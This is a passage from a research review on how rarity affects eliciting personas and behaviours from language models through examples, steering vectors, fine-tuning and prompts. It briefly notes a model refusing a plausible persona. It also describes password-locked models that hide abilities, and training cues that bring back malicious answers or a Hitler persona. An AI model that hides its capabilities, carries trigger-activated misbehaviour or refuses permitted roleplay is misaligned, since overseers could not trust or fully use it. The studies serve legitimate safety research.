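If the persona's default rate is 1 per cent, b is −4.6. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and no steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 19 per cent after 10 examples, 50 per cent after 21 and 97 per cent after 64. The table gives the crossover for this and two other default rates, and the effect of changing γ or steering the model.

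| Default rate | b | Examples needed with γ = 1 | With γ = 2 | With γ = 1 and steering that adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 5 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 21 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 85 | 21 | 52 |

A persona a thousand times rarer needs about 17 times as many examples, rather than the roughly four times as many it would need if every example added the same amount of evidence, because later examples add so little. Doubling γ cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter for every persona. A persona with a default rate of 0.01 per cent and a γ of 2 needs 21 examples, the same number as one with a default rate of 1 per cent and a γ of 1.

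### How well the formula fits

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 29 steering magnitudes with the 25 prompt lengths. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out up to three neighbouring magnitudes, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured results averaged 0.98 over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

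The formula did about as well on the other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points. In Gemma-2-9B, both correlations were 0.97. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98, although that model started to match the personas after only a few examples.

These figures are impressive for a formula with four adjustable parameters, but they slightly overstate how well it predicts. Many of the measurements lie near 0 or 100 per cent, where any S-shaped curve would come close. The magnitudes left out of the fit were also close to ones included in it, so in most cases the formula only had to fill a small gap. The crossover points are a harder test, because a small error in the log odds moves them by several examples.

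Bigelow and colleagues also tested traits that the model shows by default, such as openness. If b is positive, the persona's answer is already more likely, so there is no crossover to predict unless negative steering first pushes the odds below even. The model's response to steering followed the same S-shaped curve, but the correlation fell to 0.87. The probability sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off sooner than the formula predicts. We would expect a weaker correlation if most measurements are bunched near the top, but the different shape suggests that the formula itself fits common traits less well.

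The last task did not involve a persona. The examples paired sentences from financial news with wrong sentiment labels, following a fixed rotation among three labels, and the model had to continue the pattern. The correlation was 0.96, but the model needed far more examples than for any persona. That difference does not favour either account. It would fit the competition account because wrong labels are presumably rare by default, and the capability account because working out the rotation takes some skill.

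### Where steering fails

The a·m term holds only for a limited range of magnitudes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the response was S-shaped for magnitudes from −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two concerned with nihilism. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50 per cent, even after many examples.

Small vector magnitudes had less effect on narcissism than on the other four personas, and the magnitude had to be larger for narcissism before the model's behaviour broke down. Bigelow and colleagues also computed the vector from prompts that already contained several examples, and found it weaker than the ordinary one when both were scaled to the same length. They have no explanation for this.

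Five personas are too few to tell how common such failures are. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors the same way for Llama 2 7B chat and studied 36 sets of yes/no questions from the collection by Perez and colleagues. For many behaviours, steering was unreliable, and the size of its effect varied from question to question. Steering worked better where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

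*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict part of this. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked. The two results may be compatible, because Braun's measure of separation compares the distance between the groups with the spread within them, and groups can overlap heavily even when their averages are far apart.

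*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives independent theoretical support for the S-shaped curve. It analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which each concept is a separate group of words. It proves that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the steering magnitude grows, while most of the concept's individual words become more likely and then less likely again. Tests on eleven language models supported the theory. At high magnitudes the probability concentrates on a few words, so the model may be expressing the right concept in increasingly distorted language, which an experiment with yes/no answers would not detect.

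In theory, steering does resemble prompting in one way, as an extreme starting point slows both. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) extends behaviour expectation bounds to steering. In its analysis, the average score rises in proportion to the steering magnitude unless it starts very close to −1, in which case the experimenter has to steer some distance before the score rises at that rate. In the same analysis, a model is most helpful with little or no steering and becomes less helpful as the magnitude increases.

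### Whether rarer personas need more examples

Within a single persona, the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues support the competition account quite well. When steering the model away from a persona lowered that persona's starting odds, the model needed more examples to adopt it, and the increase was roughly as predicted. Steering towards the persona reduced the number needed. The questions and examples stayed the same throughout, so neither capability nor the content of the prompt can explain the shift. The result also counts against the strong form of the prompt-conditioned account, at least for prompts of this format, because the starting odds helped to predict the effect of a given number of examples.

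Comparing different personas is harder, because b, γ and α all vary between them. The formula was tested on held-out steering magnitudes, but never on a held-out persona. For example, nobody estimated γ and α from the other four personas and then used narcissism's default frequency to predict how many examples it would take. The correlation of 0.97 for crossover points doesn't establish that the formula can predict this either, because each persona contributes a series of crossovers at different magnitudes, and much of the agreement could come from the effect of steering within each series.

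Narcissism's crossover came later than those of the other personas. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the delay to weaker evidence rather than greater rarity, because examples and steering both had less effect on this persona. If they are right, the number of examples needed depended on γ as well as on rarity, so someone who predicted the order of the crossovers from default frequency alone could have put narcissism in the wrong place.

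It would help to compare each persona's measured rate without examples with its crossover point without steering. If rarity mainly determined how many examples a persona needs, the two rankings should agree closely. The measured rate is one of the 725 averages used in each fit, so it partly constrains b, but b also has to fit the rest of the curve. Five personas would still be a small sample, and because the researchers chose personas that the model picks up within 128 examples, any very rare persona with weak evidence would be missing. Leaving out such cases could make the relation between rarity and difficulty look weaker or stronger than it is.

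It is also doubtful whether b is a prior in the full sense. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives "yes" a probability of 30 per cent, its later predictions must also average 30 per cent over the data it expects to see. In three experiments, language models violated this condition, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formula can still describe the curves accurately, but this does not show that the model stores a prior for each persona and updates it.

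Steering is also an artificial way to make a persona rare. It acts on every token at one layer, and it may change how the model processes the examples as well as the persona's starting odds. In practice, training makes personas rare, and Arora and colleagues have fitted a related Bayesian scaling law to models that had been through such training.

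## Making a behaviour rarer by training, then prompting for it

Two behaviours that differ in frequency usually differ in other ways too, such as how much skill they take. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, until it shows a single behaviour less often. They then test whether that behaviour takes more prompting than before. However, fine-tuning may also change what the model can do or how it responds to prompts.

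Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, developed a way to distinguish these changes. They measure how the probability of a behaviour rises as they add examples of it to the prompt, fit an equation to the curve, and compare the fitted numbers before and after training.

### Prior, per-example probability and learning efficiency

The equation treats the model as weighing up tasks, where a task is anything that examples can demonstrate, from a persona to a type of puzzle. After n examples of the target task, the probability of another correct example is

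p(n) = (ρ<sub>+</sub>P<sub>+</sub><sup>Kn+1</sup> + ρ<sub>−</sub>P<sub>−</sub><sup>Kn+1</sup>) / (ρ<sub>+</sub>P<sub>+</sub><sup>Kn</sup> + ρ<sub>−</sub>P<sub>−</sub><sup>Kn</sup>).

The prior ρ<sub>+</sub> is the weight of the target task before any examples, and ρ<sub>−</sub> is the weight of everything else. The per-example probability P<sub>+</sub> is the probability of a correct example if the model is doing the target task, and P<sub>−</sub> is its probability otherwise. The learning efficiency K sets how much each example counts. Arora and colleagues added it because examples differ in length and informativeness.

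The log odds of the target task after n examples are then log(ρ<sub>+</sub>/ρ<sub>−</sub>) + Kn log(P<sub>+</sub>/P<sub>−</sub>), so every example adds the same amount. Later examples add less in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues use to derive their crossover point.

Training can make a persona harder to bring out by changing any of the three quantities. Suppose a gloomy persona starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000, a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.9, a P<sub>−</sub> of 0.1 and a K of 0.2.

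| Effect of training | Examples needed for even odds | Level at which the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16 | 90% |
| Prior falls to 1 in 10,000 | about 21 | 90% |
| K falls to 0.1 | about 31 | 90% |
| P<sub>+</sub> falls to 0.5 | about 21 | 50% |

A tenfold drop in the prior and a drop in P<sub>+</sub> each raise the number of examples needed to about 21. Enough examples restore the persona completely after the drop in the prior. But after the drop in P<sub>+</sub>, the model has partly lost its knowledge of the persona, so it gives the persona's answer only half the time, however many examples it gets.

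### Five artificial sources of text

Arora and colleagues first tried the method on models whose training they controlled. They generated text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They trained small language models, with 8 to 114 million weights, on an equal mix of the five. Each in-context example was a string of 3 to 10 symbols from one process, and the researchers recorded the probability the language model gave to the last symbol.

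Here the true prior was known to be one fifth for each process, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. The fitted K was higher for longer strings, which carry more information. Both results suggest that the fitted values correspond roughly to the quantities they are named after, at least in this setting.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from only one process. A little of this supervised training shifted the prior strongly towards that process and left the models' knowledge of the other four largely intact. The shift was abrupt, and larger models needed more training before it happened. Heavier training also lowered the per-example probabilities of the other processes.

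Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a broader effect, lowering the per-example probabilities of all five processes, including the favoured one. Each training pair contained a preferred text from the favoured process and a rejected text from one of the others. DPO rewards only raising the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected text's, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

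The equation fitted less well as training went on, so the fitted numbers are least reliable for the models that changed most. The equation's typical error was 3 to 5 per cent of the average measured probability after the lightest supervised training, and about 11 per cent after the heaviest.

### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared two released versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Base and Instruct. Their tests included three of the persona question sets that Bigelow and colleagues used (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and a set of harmful requests with compliant replies. They put as many examples into the prompt as would fit.

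Instruct had a lower prior than Base for the three personas and the harmful replies. But with enough examples, the estimated weight of the unwanted behaviour rose close to its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task, possibly because it uses much less compute than pretraining.

The results in the paper's appendix are less tidy. For the personas, K was two to four times lower in Instruct than in Base, which alone would mean two to four times as many examples were needed, even with an unchanged prior. But P<sub>+</sub> was close to 1 in Instruct and only about 0.6 in Base, which would reduce the number Instruct needed. If P<sub>−</sub> were 0.5 in both versions, each psychopathy example would add about 0.03 to the log odds in Base and 0.04 in Instruct, so Instruct would learn slightly more from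 each example despite its lower K.

For the harmful replies, P<sub>+</sub> fell from 0.85 in Base to 0.39 in Instruct, which suggests that more than the prior changed. This estimate is shaky, because the equation fitted Instruct's harmful replies much worse than its persona answers, and the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase. Still, the fitted numbers don't fully support the claim that only the prior changed.

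The Bayesian equation was about as accurate as equations that contain no prior, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two versions of a power law. In the toy models, the Bayesian equation predicted best when given only the first 5 per cent of each curve, but when given the first half, it was the most accurate for only one of five model sizes.

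### What else post-training changes

The personas in these experiments are familiar types, and the examples only have to indicate which one to play. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the examples contain information the model could not know in advance, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. It compared base and instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, which also used examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

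The drop in accuracy was often small, but the tuned models became far too confident. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent after tuning, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the probability it typically gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22 per cent to about 2 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override with examples. This would fit the competition account, but they did not test it against their other explanations, such as too much training on tasks with a single right answer.

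Prompts that ask for variety don't fully reverse the change either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories from matching base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models' stories were much less diverse, even when the models brainstormed ideas first or were told to write several different stories in one conversation.

The missing answers often seem to be suppressed rather than lost. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models kept giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, yet correctly described the distribution they were supposed to draw from. The repetition got worse with every stage of post-training. When *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored the pretrained weights in only one block of a tuned model's layers, the model gave a wider range of correct answers to the same prompt.

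How easily a prompt can bring a behaviour back may depend as much on which weights the training changed as on how rare the behaviour became. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of simplified attention models, finds that training all the attention weights to do well without examples can badly damage a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Training only the value matrix, which determines the content that tokens pass to one another, largely avoids the damage. So two models could have similar default behaviour but respond very differently to a prompt full of examples.

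### Training a model towards one side of a disagreement

The released versions of Llama differ in many ways because their developers trained them on many things at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) changed one thing at a time. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested both copies on new questions. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4.

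In theory, preference training can work as a pure shift in log odds. Suppose every reply on the favoured side gets at least Δ more reward than every reply on the other side. Ideal training then multiplies the favoured side's original odds by at least e<sup>βΔ</sup>, where β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. With a Δ of 1 and a β of 5, the odds rise at least 148-fold. This result applies only to the prompts in the training set, and it doesn't establish what happens when a user explicitly requests the other side.

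In the experiments, supervised training made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they increasingly ignored instructions to answer from the opposite side, which they had followed well at the start. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were stronger when β was larger. The models kept following these instructions for longer in free-form answers. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words.

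The competition account predicts this much. But Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view, and their ability to recognise the right answer declined at a similar rate. They then briefly trained the final versions of Llama-3.1, in which recognition and steerability were both near zero, on recognition questions alone. Both measures rose to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults.

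The opposing answers thus stayed rare by default, but instructions that had nearly always failed to produce them now nearly always worked. This favours the capability account, because the models seem to have lost the ability to identify which answer the instruction required. The evidence isn't conclusive. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on a similar prompt. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

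### Abilities that depend on a password

Fine-tuning can also produce a behaviour that almost never appears by default but appears at full strength when the prompt contains a specific cue. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, which rarely answered the hardest problems correctly. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

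The password is a short string, so the strong behaviour is about as easy to elicit as any behaviour could be, measured by prompt length. But someone who does not know the password could need a very long search to elicit it. For the multiple-choice task, the researchers also trained the model to answer badly after a prompt with a correct worked example, so that an example alone would not elicit the strong behaviour.

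Further fine-tuning unlocked the models easily. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, although the multiple-choice task took a few hundred. In a separate toy task, models that had learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. These figures measure retraining, and may not match how much prompting the models would need.

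Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to ensure that the models resisted prompts other than the password. The experiment still shows that a short cue can reliably produce a behaviour that is extremely rare by default. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the competition account in which rarity alone determines how long the prompt must be.

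### Behaviours that return with an ordinary cue

The cue can be an ordinary sentence instead of an artificial password. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, each preceded by a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that system prompt, the fine-tuned model almost never wrote Spanish, though it still often used capitals. They think this works because the system prompt already makes Spanish likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak it everywhere.

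They used the same technique against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The technique made such answers rare, but Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts brought them back fairly easily. One of these prompts was a plain statement about the code the model writes. It did not call for malice and had not appeared in the training data.

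In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured how often malicious answers returned after several kinds of training. As cues, they used harmless requests that resembled some of the training data.

| Training | Rate on ordinary questions | Cue | Rate with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | The question mentions fishing or the sea | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
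| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chats | below 0.4% | Format the answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | Format the answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near 0% | The request is for a class | 7.1% |

The most useful comparison is between the two models trained on insecure code and ordinary chats, which both almost never gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Under the same cue, the odds of a malicious answer were about 70 times higher in the model trained on the mixture. Rates close to zero are hard to measure, so an undetected difference in default frequency could explain part of that gap. But even a tenfold difference in the default odds would leave a factor of seven unexplained. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no malicious answers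 under the coding cue, so the cue alone did not cause the other models' malicious answers.

In another experiment, the training that made a behaviour rarer also gave it a very reliable cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the resulting model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with a system prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1 per cent of replies. With it, the rate was close to 100 per cent in the nine models where the technique had worked. (All these tests used the answer format from the 90 training examples.)

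Some loosely related prompts also brought the persona back. A prompt to be funny when roleplaying produced it 90 per cent of the time in some models and had no effect on others, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often elicited it. A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt apparently mattered more than its meaning, which is consistent with the prompt-conditioned account. But when the researchers trained with a different system prompt, only prompts very similar to that one revived the persona, so the strength of this effect is hard to predict.

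### Separating rarity from the training that caused it

An intervention can change one factor while the behaviour stays the same, which a correlation across many behaviours cannot do. When Dierking and colleagues restored recognition, for example, prompting became much easier although the default frequency barely changed. The experiments on cues also show that two models with almost the same default frequency can respond very differently to the same prompt. Default frequency therefore cannot be the only thing that determines how hard prompting is, even for one behaviour in one model family.

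The effect of frequency alone is harder to show, because no training method here reliably changes only the prior. Light supervised training of the toy models comes closest. A cleaner test on a full-size model would use a behaviour that takes no skill, such as ending a reply with a question about the weather. Researchers could train copies of the model to show the behaviour at different rates, confirm that every copy still does it perfectly on explicit request, and then count how many examples each copy needs when the prompt contains no instruction. If the copies needed the same number, that would be strong evidence against the competition account. If the rarer copies needed more, researchers could repeat the test with copies that reached the same rate through different kinds of training, since any difference between those copies could not come from rarity.

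## Asking a model to voice opinions it does not hold by default

A user who wants an unusual opinion from a model can ask for it, without retraining the model or supplying dozens of examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found almost no relation between whether a model chooses an opinion by default and how well it voices that opinion when asked.

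### Default survey answers and requested statements

Liu and colleagues selected 60 stances from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, 20 each on politics, race and gender. One stance was that the US military should be much larger, and another was that it should be much smaller. They measured a model's default by giving it the original multiple-choice question and recording the probability of each answer. They measured steerability by telling the model to speak as a person with a given stance and to write statements that this person would agree with and others would not.

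They tested seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and four versions of Tulu 2, which is built on the same base models as Llama 2 Chat. The models each wrote 50 statements per persona, making 105,000 in total. GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each statement was more likely to support. The steerability score is the share of statements that support the requested stance, so a model that ignored the request would average about 50 per cent over a pair of opposing stances. GPT-4's judgements closely matched human labels on 1,200 of the statements (an F1 score of 96.3 per cent, where 100 is perfect agreement).

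Default answers explained about 2 per cent of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018, a correlation of 0.13). Models were more steerable towards their default stance 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This is evidence against the competition account, but the prompt named the stance outright, and such a strong prompt can hide the effect of a default. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100 per cent on the political stances when the prompt named no demographic group, so there were no differences between stances for the default to explain. The two measurements also used different formats, and a model's multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what it would write freely.

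The other models' scores did vary by stance. Llama 2 Chat averaged 96 per cent on some stances, but only 60 per cent on the view that women's lack of interest does not explain why so few of them hold top business jobs. The Tulu models scored about 50 per cent on that view. They may have misinterpreted the negation, which would fit the capability account, although they did well on some other stances containing "not".

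### Personas with an unusual combination of traits

Liu and colleagues also combined each stance with a demographic group. They call a persona incongruous if people in the group are less likely than others to hold the stance, as with a political liberal who wants a larger military. Such people are common in the Pew data, where 44.5 per cent of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

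| Topic of the stance | No group named | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards the unusual combinations. The gap was largest in politics, where steerability fell from 90 to 64 per cent for one of the smaller Tulu models. When models failed, they often gave the group's stereotypical opinion instead of the requested one.

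The last two columns contain the same stances, since a stance that is usual for conservatives is unusual for liberals. Each stance therefore has the same default frequency in both columns, so default frequency cannot explain the gap. The gap was wider for stances on which the two groups disagreed more (R² = 0.325).

An opinion's rarity within a persona can matter even if its default frequency does not, because the prompt changes which opinions are common. Describing the persona as a "political liberal" makes typical liberal opinions more likely, and these compete with the request to favour a larger military. The relevant frequency is therefore no longer how often the model favours a larger military by default. Liu and colleagues similarly hypothesise that models overgeneralise from the description of the group. This supports the prompt-conditioned account, but it is also compatible with a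 local form of competition, in which a persona's common opinions make its rare ones harder to elicit.

The two parts of the prompt do not seem to contribute independent evidence. For politics, naming a conflicting group cut the average odds of the requested stance from about 11 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If naming a matching group had an equal and opposite effect, the odds would rise to about 38 to 1, or 97 per cent, but the average barely changed. Perhaps a request to support a larger military already suggests a conservative, so that adding the word "conservative" tells the model little. (Averaging over models with scores near 100 per cent makes this comparison rough.)

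A model can also score high on steerability with repetitive statements, since fifty paraphrases of one sentence would count as complete success. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable model, but its statements were by far the least varied.

### Why the room left by a default matters

Steerability can also mean how far a prompt moves a model from its default. A behaviour that occurs 90 per cent of the time can rise by only 10 percentage points, while one that occurs 10 per cent of the time can rise by 90. This measure can therefore make rare behaviours look easier to steer.

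The table shows what happens when the same prompt multiplies the odds of four behaviours by nine.

| Default frequency | Frequency with the prompt | Raw rise, in percentage points | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 44% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 | 7% |

The behaviour with a default frequency of 10 per cent looks more than four times as steerable as the one at 90 per cent when steerability is measured as the raw rise in frequency. Dividing that rise by the room left below 100 per cent reverses the order. In log odds, the prompt has the same effect on all four behaviours. A study can therefore find that rarer behaviours are easier to prompt, harder to prompt or no different, depending on its measure.

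*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that takes the default into account. It covers 32 traits and beliefs from the collection by Perez and colleagues and uses the same kind of yes-or-no questions as the experiments with up to 128 examples. The model's answers without steering form its base profile, a probability distribution for how strongly it shows the trait. To steer the model, the researchers list k statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, and they call k the steering budget.

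For steering towards a trait, the steerability index is

γ<sub>k</sub> = [W(p, p<sub>max</sub>) − W(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>max</sub>)] / W(p<sub>max</sub>, p<sub>min</sub>).

Here p is the base profile and p<sub>k</sub> is the profile with k statements. p<sub>max</sub> and p<sub>min</sub> are the profiles the model would have if all or none of its answers showed the trait. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If two profiles are each concentrated near one value, the distance between them is roughly the difference between those values, so a trait that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 has an index of about 0.05. The index for steering away from a trait swaps p<sub>max</sub> and p<sub>min</sub> and uses the profile after steering in that direction.

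Miehling and colleagues distinguish a skewed default from resistance. A model with a skewed default has little room to move in one direction, and they call this room the steering capacity, W(p, p<sub>max</sub>). A resistant model moves little even though it has room. Llama 3 8B had a base value of 0.978 for agreeableness, so no prompt could make it much more agreeable, and a tiny positive index would not indicate resistance.

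The index alone doesn't separate the two, because it divides by the full range instead of the steering capacity. At a default of 0.90, it cannot exceed about 0.10 even if the prompt works perfectly. It has to be read alongside the capacity, as in this table. The base values are the published ones averaged over all 32 dimensions, and the shifts are the published averages for one steering statement.

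| Model | Average default | Room to rise | Actual rise | Room to fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Granite 7B, an IBM model, could have shifted far in either direction but shifted little, which indicates resistance. Llama 3 8B moved much further away from the listed traits than towards them, but most of that difference reflects its default. If we treat the averages as a single behaviour, the statement multiplied the odds by about 10 in one direction and divided them by about 13 in the other. This estimate is rough because the shifts cover four groups of dimensions, not all 32, and averages can hide large differences between traits.

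In all six models, a single statement raised ethical views the most on average. For Llama 3 8B, the index was 0.42 for ethics, 0.20 for personality, 0.17 for politics and 0.10 for a group of risk-related traits. This may also be partly because some ethical views had low defaults, such as 0.21 for moral nihilism, and so had more room to rise. More statements usually moved a model further. Miehling and colleagues conclude that defaults have a significant role in steerability, but they do not report how well a trait's default predicts its resistance after accounting for the available room.

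### Default preferences in newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer work supports the finding, with some exceptions, that a model's default opinion only weakly predicts how easily it can be prompted to voice a different one.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is one of the exceptions. It used 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a doctor's choice between transplant patients, and asked models whether characters who put one value above another would accept a certain action. It measured steerability as the shift in a model's answers divided by the largest shift possible. Across ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger default preference for one value tended to make a model harder to steer towards the rival value (a rank correlation of −0.243).

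The correlation was strong for Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547) but not significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. It covered only the quarter or so of value pairs that occurred in more than 16 dilemmas. Dividing each shift by the room available can also produce such a correlation by itself. In the table with the ninefold prompt, a value with a 90 per cent default covers 88 per cent of its room, while its rival at 10 per cent covers only 44 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with a simple log-odds version of the competition account, but it does not show that preferred values are harder to prompt against than that account predicts.

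*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) avoided most of this problem by measuring shifts in log odds. The study gave five models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, forced choices such as whether to save a group of young people or old people. It then added a cue in favour of one group and, in a separate run, a matching cue in favour of the other. One cue stated the user's preference. The study also used questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

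Cues often shifted the log odds further in one direction than the other, whereas a cue that carried equal evidence in both directions would shift them equally far each way, whatever the default. Even where a model had no detectable default preference, about 40 per cent of cases on the life-saving task and BBQ showed a significantly larger shift in one direction. Across 1,498 combinations of model, task and cue, the strength of the default preference explained 16 per cent of the variation in how lopsided the shifts were, and only 7 to 12 per cent within each of the three tests.

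The direction of the relationship also differed between tasks. On the life-saving task, models were easier to push towards the group they already preferred (a correlation of 0.26). On BBQ, they were easier to push away from it (−0.37). The ceiling may also contribute to the BBQ result, because a finite number of samples limits how high the measured log odds can go. The DailyDilemmas result is unclear, because the correlation is −0.36 in the paper's main text but 0.07 in an appendix.

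Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. These reversals made up 17.7 per cent of the significant shifts on the life-saving task and 10.5 per cent on BBQ, but 73 per cent on BBQ for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In models that wrote out their reasoning, reversals often came with arguments about fairness or discrimination. A competition account that assigns each kind of cue a fixed strength cannot explain them. Defaults were still relevant, since cues against a model's preferred group on the life-saving task backfired twice as often as cues in its favour (26 per cent compared with 13 per cent).

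### Unusual personas in newer models

Several newer studies also find that unusual combinations of traits are hard to elicit, although none repeats Liu and colleagues' comparison exactly. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, which places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Most models leaned left and libertarian by default. The left-wing authoritarian persona was the one that failed to make most models more authoritarian. If distance from the default determined difficulty, the right-wing authoritarian persona should have been the hardest to elicit, because it is opposite the default on both axes.

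Larger models separated the personas more clearly, so the problem may shrink with scale. The wording of the prompt matters too. Debevc and colleagues cite Lutz and colleagues (2025), who found that detailed descriptions of a persona's values elicited ideologically unusual answers much better than short labels did.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 3 models with 7 or 8 billion weights the backstories of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict the respondents' answers. With a prompt alone, average accuracy was only 27 to 29 per cent. All three models scored exactly 13.8 per cent on politics and 24.5 per cent on journalism, probably because they gave much the same answers whoever the respondent was. Chu and colleagues attribute such errors to models reverting to generic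 opinions. Extra training on personas raised average accuracy to between 38 and 41 per cent. These averages combine usual and unusual personas, so they do not show how much accuracy differed between the two.

A model can also reject a combination of traits. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant and treated the persona as contradictory, although such people exist.

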